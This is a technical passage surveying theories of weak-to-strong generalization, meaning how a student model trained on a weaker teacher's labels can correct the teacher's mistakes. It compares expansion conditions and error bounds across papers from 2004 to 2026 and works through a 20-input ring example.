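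For each of 200 new images per class, they adjusted the vector that produced it in 2,000 small steps. The steps kept the new image close to the original while pushing the classifier towards a wrong label. For 20% of the images, this search found a mislabelled image within a distance of 19.765 in pixel space. If that distance defines neighbours, the mislabelled images make up about 6% of the population and their neighbourhood about 20%, so the growth factor is about 3.2. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 generated images were much farther away than that.

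Wei and colleagues then used the classifier as a teacher for 100,000 unlabelled images and penalised the student for inconsistency. Accuracy rose from 93.74% to 95.69%. Excluding neighbours almost identical to their originals, the student correctly labelled 67% of the mislabelled neighbours from the search. It most often corrected those closest to their originals, as we would expect if correct labels spread between neighbours.

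This evidence is only suggestive. The factor of 3.2 is just above the minimum of 3 in the pseudolabel theorem, but it is the factor for a single set, the mistakes from all ten classes combined. The theorem requires every small set within each class to expand, and the combined factor could still be 3.2 if one cluster of mistakes had no correctly labelled neighbours.

The result also depends on the radius, and a larger radius would have given a larger factor. The radius appears to be the distance within which a fifth of the searches succeeded. Separation should limit the radius, but Wei and colleagues judged separation by eye. They describe the radius as an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but that number seems to be the squared radius divided by the number of pixels. If so, the root-mean-square change per colour value would be about 0.09.

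Expansion may also be more likely for BigGAN images than for photographs, because a small change to BigGAN's input vector usually produces a small change in the image. The 67% figure also has no control. The search was for images that one particular classifier mislabels, and a newly trained classifier might label many of them correctly anyway.

In the same paper, Wei and colleagues report indirect evidence from six standard domain-adaptation tasks, mostly with images of digits, signs and objects. Students trained on pseudolabels were more accurate than the teacher in all six, and a consistency penalty added between 0.3 and 19.1 percentage points. In three tasks the teacher mislabelled more than a third of the target images, which is too many for the theorem to guarantee improvement, but the students still improved. Most of these figures come from single runs, and they give the best accuracy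 reached during training. The experiments support using a consistency penalty but do not measure expansion.

### Estimating c with a neighbour oracle

The 2024 condition is easier to test because only sets generated by students have to expand. For expansion from Good to Bad, let U be the correctly labelled inputs on which a given student is right and consistent. Lang and colleagues estimate the expansion of U as follows.

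1. Draw a sample from Good and find the share of it that lies in U.
2. Draw a sample from Bad. For each input x in it, ask a *neighbour oracle* for one neighbour n(x) in Good. If n(x) lies in U, then x is a neighbour of U.
3. Divide the share of the Bad sample for which n(x) lies in U by the share from the first step. Call the result ĉ(U).
4. Repeat for other students and take the smallest ratio.

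Suppose 80 of 100 mislabelled reviews have their oracle neighbour in U, and U contains 950 of 1,000 correctly labelled reviews. The estimate is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The oracle returns only one neighbour per input, so the procedure misses inputs whose returned neighbour is outside U but which have another neighbour in U. This lowers the estimate, which makes it conservative.

Sampling error can raise the estimate, and Lang and colleagues bound this effect in their Theorem 5.1. Let A be the set that supplies the inputs for the oracle (here Bad) and B the set that contains U (here Good), with n_A and n_B sampled inputs. Let q̄ be the smallest share of B that any of the student-generated sets holds. The *VC dimension* V of these sets is the size of the largest collection of inputs from which they can pick out every possible subset. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set U satisfies

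ĉ(U) − c(U) ≤ 4(1 + 4/√g) · √( [V log(2em/V) + log(8/δ)] / (n_A q̄²) ),

where c(U) is the same ratio in the population, g = n_B q̄/n_A and m = n_A + n_B. The May 2024 version prints 4 + √g where this formula has 1 + 4/√g, but its proof leads to the formula above. The printed version would be too optimistic when g is below 1.

The proof first bounds the error for one fixed set, then counts how many subsets of the sample the family can pick out. For two classes, the sets of student mistakes have a VC dimension no larger than that of the student's hypothesis class. This bound does not account for removing inconsistent inputs, which could make the family more complex.

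The theorem shows that expansion can be tested in principle, but it requires large samples. Even if V is only 1, keeping the overestimate below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes more than 25,000 inputs from A. Based on the published percentages, the two-word review rule mislabels only about 100 negative and 160 positive reviews in the IMDb test set.

Finding the worst set in the sample is still intractable, so Lang and colleagues use a heuristic search. They train five students, each on a random 80% of the labelled training reviews, and report the smallest of the five ratios. They argue that the training procedure is deterministic once its data are fixed, so only the students it could produce from some training sample matter. But the smallest ratio among five sets can't be lower than the smallest among all the sets that matter, so the search can overstate c. Any two of the training subsets also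 share about 80% of their reviews, so the five students are probably similar.

This problem matters less for explaining how those five students behaved, because the proof of pseudolabel correction uses expansion only for the set that each student generates. A guarantee for a student that hasn't been trained yet needs the true minimum.

### Film reviews with paraphrases as neighbours

The IMDb experiment pairs the two-word rule with SentenceBERT students and treats a review's paraphrases as its neighbours. If both words occur in a review, the rule uses the more frequent one.

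The oracle turns a labelled review into an unlabelled one using a paraphrase model that cannot produce either word. To get from Bad to Good, GPT-4 then rewrites one sentence of that paraphrase to include the word that matches the true label. For example, "an incredible burden" becomes "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on true labels rejects paraphrases whose sentiment seems to have changed.

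The table gives the smallest expansion and the largest student error and disagreement that Lang and colleagues report across the five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion from Good to Bad | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

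The bound is below the teacher's error for negative reviews, where the student improved on the teacher, and above it for positive reviews, where the worst student did not improve. The theory is right in both cases, but two cases are limited evidence.

Lang and colleagues computed the table from the sharper bound, which gives 0.05 for negative reviews, while the headline formula, D + α(1 − 3c/2), would give 0.09. A consistent student that disagrees with this teacher on only 12% of negative reviews must be right on about 97% of Good, rather than just three quarters. For positive reviews, the same calculation gives 75%, so both bounds give 0.37.

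The student's error of 0.04 on negative reviews is probably too low to be a worst case. The same paper gives a mean accuracy of 95.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the worst run must have had an error above 5%. That is still about half the teacher's error, but it is no longer clearly below the bound.

### What the measurement leaves out

Lang and colleagues computed the bound without the inconsistency term, so it could fail for an actual student. For negative reviews, each percentage point of inconsistency would add about 0.23 points to the bound. If c stayed the same, the bound would remain below the teacher's error until the student was inconsistent on about 26% of these reviews.

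The word-count student from the earlier sections shows why this term matters. It copies the teacher, so it is right on all of Good, including every paraphrase that the oracle places there. If we ignore consistency, its measured expansion is 1 and its disagreement is 0. For negative reviews, the sharper upper bound on its error is then −14%, which is impossible. The copy corrects nothing, because it is inconsistent. A high measured c is therefore evidence of correction only if the student is also consistent.

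A consistent student that qualifies for the theorem must disagree with the teacher on at least cα, or 9%, of negative reviews. The SentenceBERT student disagrees on 12%, so it passes this check. The check would rule out an exact copy of the teacher but could miss a moderately inconsistent student.

The filter for changed sentiment could also affect the estimates. It appears to be the same kind of classifier as the student, a linear one on SentenceBERT vectors, but trained on true labels. It therefore tends to keep paraphrases that the student is likely to classify correctly, which would raise the measured expansion of the student's right answers and lower that of its mistakes.

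Lang and colleagues also measured expansion from Bad to Good, which their restatement of the 2020 theorem uses. It was 0.17 for negative reviews, slightly above the required minimum of 0.12, and 0.32 for positive reviews, well below the required 0.49. The 2020 theorem therefore applies only to negative reviews, where these rounded figures give a bound of roughly 6%, close to the bound from Lang and colleagues' own theory.

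### The unlabelled reviews

The next table gives the corresponding figures for the 94% of reviews that the rule leaves unlabelled.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of mistakes into Good | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion of right answers into Bad | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's worst error | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are better than random guessing. They depend heavily on expansion into Bad, since the weaker theorem that uses only expansion into Good would give bounds of about 84% for negative reviews and 58% for positive ones.

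The bound for positive reviews is close to the student's error and fairly stable. For negative reviews, the denominator in the formula is only about 0.035, so small changes in the inputs change the bound a lot. Disagreements of 11.5% and 12.5% both round to the reported 12%, but they give bounds of about 21% and 50%. The theorem also requires the student to be inconsistent on less than about 2% of unlabelled negative reviews, compared with about 21% of positive ones. The paper does not report whether the student met this requirement.

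The low value of 0.16 means the student rarely made mistakes on paraphrases of reviews that the rule had correctly labelled negative. Reviews that contain "horrible" may be plainly negative even without the word, and the sentiment filter probably removed some of the harder paraphrases.

### Language-model teachers

No later measurement of c appears to have been published for any kind of teacher, including language models. The closest later work is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), whose theorem assumes a version of the 2024 condition. For pairs of pretrained models, the paper estimates the *overlap density*, the share of inputs that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. The method looks for inputs on which the weak model is confident but whose vectors align with those of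 inputs on which it is not confident. This requires no paraphrases or true labels, but the resulting share cannot be converted into c.

Measuring c is harder when the teacher is a language model. The oracle would have to generate paraphrases of a review and query the teacher until it gave one the desired label, whereas with the two-word rule the oracle can move a review between Good, Bad and Unlabelled by requiring or banning a word.

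Such paraphrases might also be rare. The two-word rule is an unusually inconsistent teacher, because changing one word can reverse its label. A language model is more likely to give a review and its paraphrase the same label, whether that label is right or wrong. Few of its mistakes would then have correctly labelled neighbours, and c could be much lower than in the IMDb experiment.

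## Later weak-to-strong theories, with and without neighbourhoods

Expansion is hard to measure when the teacher is a language model, so it matters whether a student can outperform such a teacher without expansion. Some theories published since 2024 keep the neighbourhoods of Lang and colleagues but change what those neighbourhoods connect. Others use no neighbourhoods and derive the student's improvement from how the student is trained.

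### Easy and hard patterns

Shin and colleagues' overlap density is based on easy and hard patterns in the data, which suggests how a student could outperform its teacher. The teacher cannot use the hard pattern, so it labels inputs with the easy pattern fairly reliably but does badly on inputs with only the hard one. Inputs with both patterns, the *overlap*, get mostly correct labels because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn from them how to use the hard pattern. It can then classify hard-only inputs better than its teacher.

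The two patterns resemble the two views in co-training, except that the student sees both, so it could copy the teacher by using the easy pattern alone. If inputs with the same hard pattern count as neighbours, a student that did this would be inconsistent, because it would label many overlap inputs correctly and their hard-only neighbours wrongly.

The theorem applies robust expansion to these groups. In each class, the student's right answers on correctly labelled overlap inputs must expand, with factor c, into the hard-only inputs that the teacher mislabels. Let e be the teacher's error rate on hard-only inputs, D_h the share of them on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and v the share of correctly labelled overlap inputs on which the student is right and η-robust. If the student fits the overlap labels well enough for v to exceed the threshold q, then

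student's error on hard-only inputs ≤ D_h + e − 2cev.

The proof follows the 2024 one. Correct answers on the overlap spread to at least a fraction cv of the teacher's mistakes on hard-only data, and each correction counts twice. With e = D_h = 40%, c = 0.8 and v = 95%, the bound is about 19%, less than half of the teacher's error.

Overlap density does not appear in this bound, so the guarantee is the same whether the overlap makes up 1% or 50% of the data. The theorem uses the overlap only as the place where expansion starts, although Shin and colleagues present the result as showing that the benefit depends on overlap density. Density does matter in their informal argument, because a student needs enough overlap examples to learn the hard pattern. A companion theorem for unlabelled hard-only inputs similarly adapts the weaker 2024 coverage bound, which uses expansion into Good alone.

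Shin and colleagues do vary the density in their experiments. On 19 datasets, they used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to label training data for one with 8 billion, and varied the share of detected overlap inputs in the student's training set from 0% to 100%. Students generally improved as the share rose. On datasets with few overlap inputs, however, a high share left little training data, and the student could do worse than the teacher. The detection method treats inputs on which the teacher has low confidence as hard-only, so raising the overlap share probably also made the labels more accurate, which may explain some of the improvement. In a simulation where the true groups were known, the gain was mainly on hard-only inputs, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

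### Reward models for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a chain of reasoning, not just the final answer. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train one in *DC-W2S* for questions about how suppressing one gene affects another. They generate 351,000 chains of reasoning, too many for experts to check, so language models supply the step labels. One model judges each step directly. Others continue the reasoning from that step, and the label depends on how often they reach the right final answer. A majority vote produces the pseudolabel.

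They choose training steps using two scores. *Self-consensus* measures how far the labelling methods agree on a step. *Neighbourhood consensus* averages self-consensus over the 20 most similar steps, without comparing those steps' labels. If the methods unanimously approve half of a step's neighbours and unanimously reject the other half, its neighbourhood consensus is still perfect. A high score is therefore not evidence that labels vary smoothly or that expansion holds.

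The accompanying theorem keeps the main parts of the 2024 framework: the division into Good and Bad, expansion from Good to Bad, and η-robust students. It differs by using *soft* membership. A step whose pseudolabel is right with probability p counts towards Good with weight p and towards Bad with weight 1 − p. For a fully consistent student, the bound on its error is

(D − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

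Rearranging this gives exactly the sharper bound of Lang and colleagues. With α = D = 10% and c = 0.8, both equal 4.4%.

The soft weights do extend the framework to random mistakes. Suppose each step's label is wrong with the same probability α. Any set of steps then contains the same fraction of Good as of Bad, so c = 1 even if each step's only neighbour is itself. The bound becomes (D − α)/(1 − 2α), which is the formula for co-training with independent views.

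Other changes make the theorem more demanding or leave gaps. Chan and colleagues require every large enough set of steps on which the student is η-robust to expand, whereas Lang and colleagues require this only of sets that students generate. Chan and colleagues also treat both classes together, so they need a separate assumption that neighbouring steps have the same true label. Their definition of expansion counts all neighbours of a set, but the proof uses only the neighbours to which the student gives the same label, and the definition does not guarantee enough of these. Lang and colleagues introduced robust neighbourhoods for this purpose, and using them here would close the gap. The definition also measures sets by probability, while later steps of the proof treat the same quantities as shares of Good and Bad, as the formula above does.

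The experiments provide little evidence about expansion. On a type of cell left out of training, a reward model trained only on steps that scored high on both measures reached an average F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of 63.4%. Adding steps that scored high only on neighbourhood consensus raised this to 64.7%, but adding steps that scored low on both also raised it, to 64.2%. There were no expert labels for individual steps, so the student's actual error cannot be compared with the bound. The labelling models also had access to the correct final answers, which teachers in weak-to-strong experiments usually lack.

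### Representations, variance and regularisation

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) object that Lang et al. and Shin et al. attribute correction entirely to underfitting, where the student fails to fit some of the teacher's mistakes. Large networks can also fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new inputs, which is called *benign overfitting*.

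They study regression, where labels are numbers and error is the average squared difference from the truth. Teacher and student are linear functions on top of fixed representations, such as the vectors a pretrained network produces. Each representation has *principal* directions, in which the training sample reflects the population well. In the remaining directions, different inputs are nearly orthogonal or have very small values. A student can use these directions to memorise individual labels with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

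The main result compares the student with the same model trained on true labels. The difference between them depends on the part of the true labels that the student's principal directions can express and the teacher's cannot. That part is missing from the teacher's labels, so the student does not learn it. Teacher errors outside the student's principal directions do not carry over to new inputs, even if the student fits them during training.

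Xue and colleagues turn this into a measure that needs no labels for the task. They report that it correlates strongly with student performance in experiments on eight datasets with 150 small transformers and 52 language models. In some of these experiments they finetuned entire language models, which goes beyond the linear setting. However, the measure concerns how far the student falls short of the same model trained on true labels. That model could itself be poor, so a small shortfall does not guarantee that the student beats the teacher.

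Their objection applies to Lang and colleagues' informal explanation and to the theorem that requires strict consistency, but less clearly to the robust version. In that theorem, D measures disagreement over the whole population, and the training inputs are a tiny part of it. A student could memorise every wrong training label and still correct most of the teacher's mistakes on new inputs. It would give each memorised input a different label from its neighbours, but the edges to these inputs can have so little weight that the student remains η-robust. The robust theorem can therefore cover benign overfitting, although it does not explain why training would produce it.

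In three other theories from 2025, the improvement comes from different sources. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) summarise these theories alongside their own in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*.

*Discrepancies Are Virtue* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) concerns the teacher's *variance*, the part of its error that changes with the random data or features used to train it. The student inherits this variance along directions that its representation shares with the teacher's and reduces it along the others. For example, if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and the student shares four of them, it inherits 40% of the variance plus whatever remains from the other six.

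*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a student in ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can beat its teacher by being better regularised. For example, suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 1, and the teacher's estimate is right on average but has a variance of 0.25. A student that shrinks this estimate by a fifth has an expected squared error of 0.2² + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20, compared with the teacher's 0.25, even though it has no information beyond the teacher's estimate.

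*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) moves to convolutional networks, which can learn their own features. It finds that stopping training early improves the student when data are abundant.

### Early stopping in random feature networks

Oliveira and Paquette calculate how much early stopping can help in a simple network. A *random feature network* has a hidden layer of random neurons that stay fixed, and training changes only the output weights. The teacher has m neurons and fits the true function as well as that width allows, with unlimited data. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the teacher's predictions, starting from zero. The setup comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev and colleagues, 2025).

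Inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, where any function splits into components of different degrees, much as a sound splits into frequencies. After training for time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of each component of the teacher's function. The rate ψ is smaller for higher degrees, so the student learns those components more slowly. If training never stops, the student's function converges to the teacher's.

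Suppose the true function has average squared size 1 and a single component, and the teacher's squared error is r. On average, the teacher reproduces a fraction 1 − r of that component, and the missing fraction contributes r² to the error. The remaining r(1 − r) is variance from the random choice of the teacher's neurons. For r = 1%, these parts are 0.01% and 0.99%. If the teacher is wide enough to learn the true function, most of the variance lies in components of higher degree than that function. A student that learns the true component but stops before learning the higher ones can therefore reduce its error to the order of r².

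No stopping time can bring the student's error below r². Let p_j be the share of the true function in component j, and r_j the fraction of that component that the teacher misses on average. The teacher's error r is the sum of p_j r_j. The student misses at least the same fraction of each component, so its error is at least the sum of p_j r_j². Because the shares p_j add up to 1, this sum is at least r².

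Functions with several components may not reach the limit. The table shows how the errors shrink as the dimension d grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| True function | Teacher's width | Teacher's error | Best student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 only | d³ | 1/d | 1/d² |
| Degree 2, plus a share of order 1/d at degree 4 | d³ | 1/d | 1/d |
| Degree 2, plus a share of order 1/d⁵ at degree 4 | d⁵ | 1/d³ | 1/d⁵ |

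In the middle row, the teacher is too narrow to learn the degree-4 component, so the student cannot recover that component from the teacher's labels and improves by at most a constant factor. In the last row, the teacher learns both components, but by the time the student has learned the small degree-4 component, it has also copied some of the teacher's variance at that degree.

These results are about formulas that replace the random errors with predictable approximations. For ReLU networks, they depend on the unproved assumption that the features behave like Gaussian ones. Simulations in up to 28 dimensions agree closely with the formulas.

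### Sufficient, but not necessary

The theories in the last two parts prove improvements without assuming expansion. Expansion may still hold in their settings, since a proof does not have to use every property that holds there.

Expansion is sufficient but not necessary in weak-to-strong learning, as it is in co-training. A small classification example shows why it is not necessary. Ten positive inputs lie at 1, 2, …, 10 and ten negative ones at −1, −2, …, −10, and the teacher mislabels only the input at 5. The student must choose a threshold and label everything above it positive. If only inputs within a distance of 0.5 are neighbours, no input has a neighbour other than itself, so nothing expands from Good to Bad. The threshold that best fits the pseudolabels still lies between −1 and 1, and it disagrees with the teacher only at 5, where it corrects the mistake. The simple hypothesis class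 is enough to produce this correction.

The example depends on the choice of neighbourhood. If inputs 1 apart count as neighbours, 5 is connected to 4 and 6, and the student's right answers expand with any c below 1.

We can always find suitable neighbourhoods after the student has corrected some mistakes. Within each class, let all inputs that the student labels correctly be neighbours of one another, and let every other input have only itself as a neighbour. The student is then perfectly consistent, and the expansion factor c is essentially the share of Bad that it corrects divided by the share of Good on which it is right. Suppose the teacher errs on 10% of a class, and the student corrects 60% of those mistakes and is right on 98% of Good. Then c is about 0.61, and the sharper 2024 bound gives 5.8%, which is the student's actual error if there are two classes. The bound doesn't explain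 the student's improvement, because we used the student's answers to define the neighbourhoods. Expansion can explain the improvement only when the neighbourhoods are fixed independently, for example as paraphrases, and even then a student can improve without expansion.

One can reply on behalf of expansion that many of the other proofs solve an easier problem. In regression, a student that minimises squared disagreement with the teacher over a convex set of functions containing the truth satisfies

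student's error ≤ teacher's error − squared disagreement.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates a student's gain over its teacher to how much the two disagree. It assumes that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Linear functions on a fixed representation form such a set. If the set also contains the target function, and the student is the member closest to the teacher, then a version of Pythagoras' theorem implies that the student's squared error is at most the teacher's minus their squared disagreement. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.25 and the squared disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

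Classification has no such rule, because the student's error also depends on where it disagrees with the teacher. Expansion provides information about this, so the regression results do not make the expansion condition redundant.

The expansion theorems of Lang and colleagues apply to any data distribution and any training method, but they take the student's consistency and its disagreement with the teacher as given. The other theories derive the student's behaviour from training, but only for a simple model and often for a particular kind of data.

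An analysis of training could supply the consistency that the expansion theorems assume, possibly through early stopping. High-degree components vary quickly between nearby inputs, so a student that stops before learning them tends to give those inputs similar predictions. However, Oliveira and Paquette do not prove consistency in the sense of Lang and colleagues, and two neighbours with similar numerical predictions can still fall on opposite sides of a classification threshold.

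## One small example under every definition

The versions of the expansion condition differ in scale and in what they require, so their constants are hard to compare without an example. A class of 20 inputs is small enough to work out every constant by hand.

The example is a class of 20 equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 20 around a ring, with no neighbours in any other class. The transformation set B(x) extends two places each way, so two inputs are neighbours if they are at most four places apart. N(x) therefore contains x and the four inputs on each side, nine in total. The teacher mislabels inputs 20 and 1, which are adjacent, so α = 10%. Where a theorem covers several classes, the others are rings of the same kind with the same teacher error.

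The student must give every input in the ring the same label. The correct label disagrees with the teacher on 2 inputs and any other label disagrees on at least 18, so training selects the correct one. The student's actual error is therefore zero however we choose the neighbourhoods, and any theorem's error bound is loose by the amount it exceeds zero.

The classes are isolated, so μ is zero here, and any bound proportional to μ is also zero. The coefficient of μ is still worth computing because it shows how much the bound would increase if the classes overlapped slightly.

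### Co-training on the ring

To apply the 2004 definition, let the two views be an input and a random member of its neighbourhood. There are 20 × 9 = 180 equally likely ordered pairs. Suppose both views are confident on the same half of the ring, inputs 1 to 10. At each end of this half, 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 neighbour connections cross the boundary, so exactly one view is confident in 2 × 20 = 40 ordered pairs. Both views are confident in 70 pairs and neither is in the other 70, so ε is at most 40/70 = 4/7.

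In this setting, ε describes how quickly correct labels spread. Suppose the learners memorise every view they see in training, and both start confident on only one input. With enough data, they are confident on 9 inputs after one round, 17 after two and all 20 after three.

Balcan and colleagues count a hypothesis as confident only when it labels an input positive. If the ring is the positive class, the teacher's two wrong labels are negative, so they count as abstentions, and one round starting from the 18 correct labels covers the whole class. If the ring is a negative class, the two wrong labels are confident positives, which the theorem doesn't allow. The procedure would then spread them to 10 inputs, then 18, then all 20, raising the error on the ring from 10% to 100%. The later theorems handle both cases because they compare the mistakes with the correct labels around them.

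### One definition, two expansion factors

Wei and colleagues use (a, c)-expansion both with and without a teacher, but with different values of a. Without a teacher, every set of up to half the class must expand. A stretch of k inputs gains four neighbours at each end, and a scattered set gains at least as many unless its neighbourhood already fills the ring. The worst case is a half-ring, which grows from 10 inputs to 18, so c = 1.8. The theorem bounds the error by 1.8/0.8 = 2.25 times μ, after the best renaming of labels.

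With a teacher, only sets no larger than the teacher's mistakes have to expand, which here means one or two inputs. Two adjacent inputs grow to 10, so c = 5. The bound is

(2/4) × 10% + (10/4)μ = 5% + 2.5μ.

The ring and its neighbourhoods haven't changed, so the factor rises from 1.8 to 5 only because this theorem considers smaller sets.

Even if the student is flexible enough to copy the teacher, minimizing the objective favors the correct student over an exact copy. The objective is (c + 1)/(c − 1) times the disagreement plus 2c/(c − 1) times the inconsistency, minus the teacher's error. With c = 5, the two weights are 1.5 and 2.5. The correct student scores 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. An exact copy has no disagreement, but it is inconsistent at inputs 18, 19, 20, 1, 2 and 3, whose transformation sets contain both labels, so it scores 2.5 × 0.3 − 0.10 = 0.65.

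The remaining 5% in the bound comes from treating probability as continuous. For a fully consistent student that disagrees with the teacher on exactly 10% of inputs, Wei and colleagues' proof limits the student's errors on inputs the teacher mislabelled to 2.5% of all inputs, and its errors on the rest to another 2.5%. Each limit equals half an input, and a student can't be wrong on half an input, so the proof implies zero error on this ring, although the published bound allows one mistake.

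### Half the ring as the source

For domain adaptation, let inputs 1 to 10 be the source and 11 to 20 the target. The source contains one of the two mislabelled inputs, so the teacher is right on 90% of it and wrong on 10%, and the margin γ is 0.8. The group is equally common in both domains, so r = 1. The joined group is the whole ring, and c is again 1.8. The bound that Cai and colleagues prove for the target error is

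max{2.8/0.8, 3} × 8μ/0.8 = 35μ.

The more direct count given earlier, which replaces the 8 by 2, lowers this to 8.75μ.

The coefficient is much larger than the 2.25 in the theorem without labels, but this bound also covers which label each class gets. The bound would still be 35μ if the teacher mislabelled every target input. The teacher would then be wrong on 11 of the 20 inputs, far above the one-third limit in the 2020 theorem. With μ = 0, the student must give the whole ring one label, and the source labels determine which one.

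### From correct labels to wrong ones

The pseudolabel-correction theorem of Lang and colleagues measures expansion from Good, the 18 correctly labelled inputs, to Bad, the two mislabelled ones. The student disagrees with the teacher on D = 10% of inputs and is consistent everywhere.

Suppose every subset of Good above the threshold q has to expand. Inputs 6 to 15 have no mislabelled neighbours, so q must be at least 10/18, or about 0.56. This is just within the theorem's limit of 0.6. If we add input 5, the set has 11 members and reaches input 1 but not input 20. It covers half of Bad, which gives a ratio of

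(1/2) / (11/18) = 9/11.

Any set of 12 or more reaches both mislabelled inputs, so this is the worst case. The definition requires a strict inequality, so c is just under 9/11, and the bound on the student's error is about 7.7%. The sharper version of the bound gives 4%.

The calculation is shorter if only student-generated sets have to expand. A student that gives the ring one label is right either on all of Good or on none of it. All of Good reaches all of Bad, so c can be arbitrarily close to 1. As c approaches 1, the bound approaches 5% and the sharper version approaches zero. The bounds for all subsets are looser because they also cover students that are right on inputs 5 to 15 and unreliable elsewhere, which this hypothesis class doesn't contain.

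The robust version weakens the guarantee again. The inputs in Good have 18 × 9 = 162 connections, counting each input's connection to itself, and 7 of them lead to each mislabelled input. If we may ignore 5% of the connections, we can drop all 7 that lead to one mislabelled input. Then c falls to just under 1/2, and the bound rises to 12.5%, above the teacher's error. For a student known only to agree with 95% of its neighbours, the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement on this ring.

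The coverage-expansion theorem applies if the teacher labels inputs 1 to 10, getting only input 1 wrong, and abstains on the rest, which is the same division as in the domain-adaptation example. The unlabelled half reaches 7 of the 9 correctly labelled inputs and the single mislabelled one. The error bound on unlabelled inputs is about 3.6% with one expansion factor just under 7/9 for both directions, and approaches zero with a separate factor for each direction.

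If the teacher mislabels input 5 instead of input 1, no unlabelled input has a mislabelled neighbour, and only the weaker coverage theorem applies, with a bound of about 12.5%. The domain-adaptation bound stays at 35μ because labels in that theory can spread along chains of neighbours, whereas the 2024 proofs use only direct neighbours.

### Narrower neighbourhoods

Now let N(x) reach only one position in each direction, as it does, for example, when B(x) contains x and the next input. The teacher and the student stay the same, and the student is still perfect.

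| Version | N(x) reaches 4 places | N(x) reaches 1 place |
|---|---|---|
| Co-training, 2004 | ε at most 4/7 | ε at most 1/7 |
| No labels, 2020 | c = 1.8, error at most 2.25μ | c = 1.2, error at most 6μ |
| With a teacher, 2020 | c = 5, error at most 5% + 2.5μ | c = 2, condition fails |
| Domain adaptation, 2021 | c = 1.8, target error at most 35μ | c = 1.2, target error at most 110μ |
| All subsets of Good, 2024 | c just under 9/11, error at most 7.7% | q = 16/18, condition fails |
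| Student-generated subsets of Good, 2024 | c just under 1, error at most 5% | c just under 1, error at most 5% |

Co-training still works but takes longer. From one confident input, the memorising learners now need ten rounds instead of three.

The 2020 condition with a teacher fails because a set of two adjacent inputs expands only to four, a factor of 2, while the theorem requires c above 3. If we put c = 2 into its formula anyway, the bound is 20%, twice the teacher's error. The training method still succeeds in this case, because under the objective with the weights for c = 2, the correct student scores 0.2, lower than the 0.3 for an exact copy of the teacher.

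The theorem without labels still applies, although it uses less information. It requires only that half-rings grow by some amount, and they grow from 10 inputs to 12. A consistent student must then treat the ring as one class, and the teacher's labels, 18 correct and 2 wrong, are more than enough to identify that class. The 2021 theorem combines these two steps, so it also still applies.

However, its coefficient of 110 makes the damage look worse than it is. Every set of up to half the ring gains at least two inputs, which is enough for constant expansion as long as μ is small. The corrected constant-expansion bound is 30μ for both rings.

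The two 2024 rows differ because 16 correctly labelled inputs now have no mislabelled neighbour. If every subset has to expand, q must be at least 16/18, or 0.89, well above the limit of 0.6. The student-generated condition applies to Good as a whole rather than to these 16 inputs separately, and Good still reaches both mistakes through inputs 2 and 19.

Adding an exact copy of the teacher to the hypothesis class would make the condition fail again, because the copy is correct and consistent on those 16 inputs. The proof would still work for the student that gives the ring one label.

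Restricting the sets would not be enough without also changing the direction of expansion. In their restatement of the 2020 theorem, Lang and colleagues also consider only student-generated sets, but require them to expand from Bad to Good. A student that labels the whole ring wrongly generates all of Bad. On the narrow ring, Bad's only neighbours in Good are inputs 2 and 19, so the expansion factor is below 2/18 = 1/9. The theorem requires a factor above α/(1 − α), which is also 1/9, so the condition fails. This student repeats the teacher's two mistakes and disagrees with the teacher on all 18 correctly labelled inputs, but the expansion condition counts only the disagreements on inputs 2 and 19.

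The narrow ring offers much less protection to students that are only robust on average. Each of the two mislabelled inputs now has a single connection to Good. Ignoring 5% of the 54 connections from Good can remove both, so robust expansion from Good to Bad disappears.

### The versions side by side

In the table, α is the teacher's error, D is the student's disagreement with the teacher, and ρ and ρ_U are the student's inconsistency on labelled and unlabelled inputs. The 2024 quantities refer to one class at a time.

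| Version | Sets that must expand | What they expand into | Demand on the student | Demand on the teacher | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training, 2004 | Pairs of confident sets that the two learners can produce | Examples on which only one view is confident | Learns from positive examples and is never confident and wrong | Some confident labels to start from, all correct | Any target error above zero, after enough rounds |
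| No labels, 2020 | Sets of up to half a class | Their class, with c above 1 | Minimises inconsistency while using every label often enough | None | max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ, after renaming the labels |
| With a teacher, 2020 | Sets up to the teacher's largest error share in any class | Their class, with c above 3 | Minimises a weighted sum of disagreement and inconsistency | Wrong on less than a third of every class | 2α/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1) |
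| Domain adaptation, 2021 | Sets of up to half a joined source and target group | Their joined group, with c above 1 | Fits the source labels best among students with inconsistency at most μ | Correct label ahead by γ on every source group | max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ on the target |
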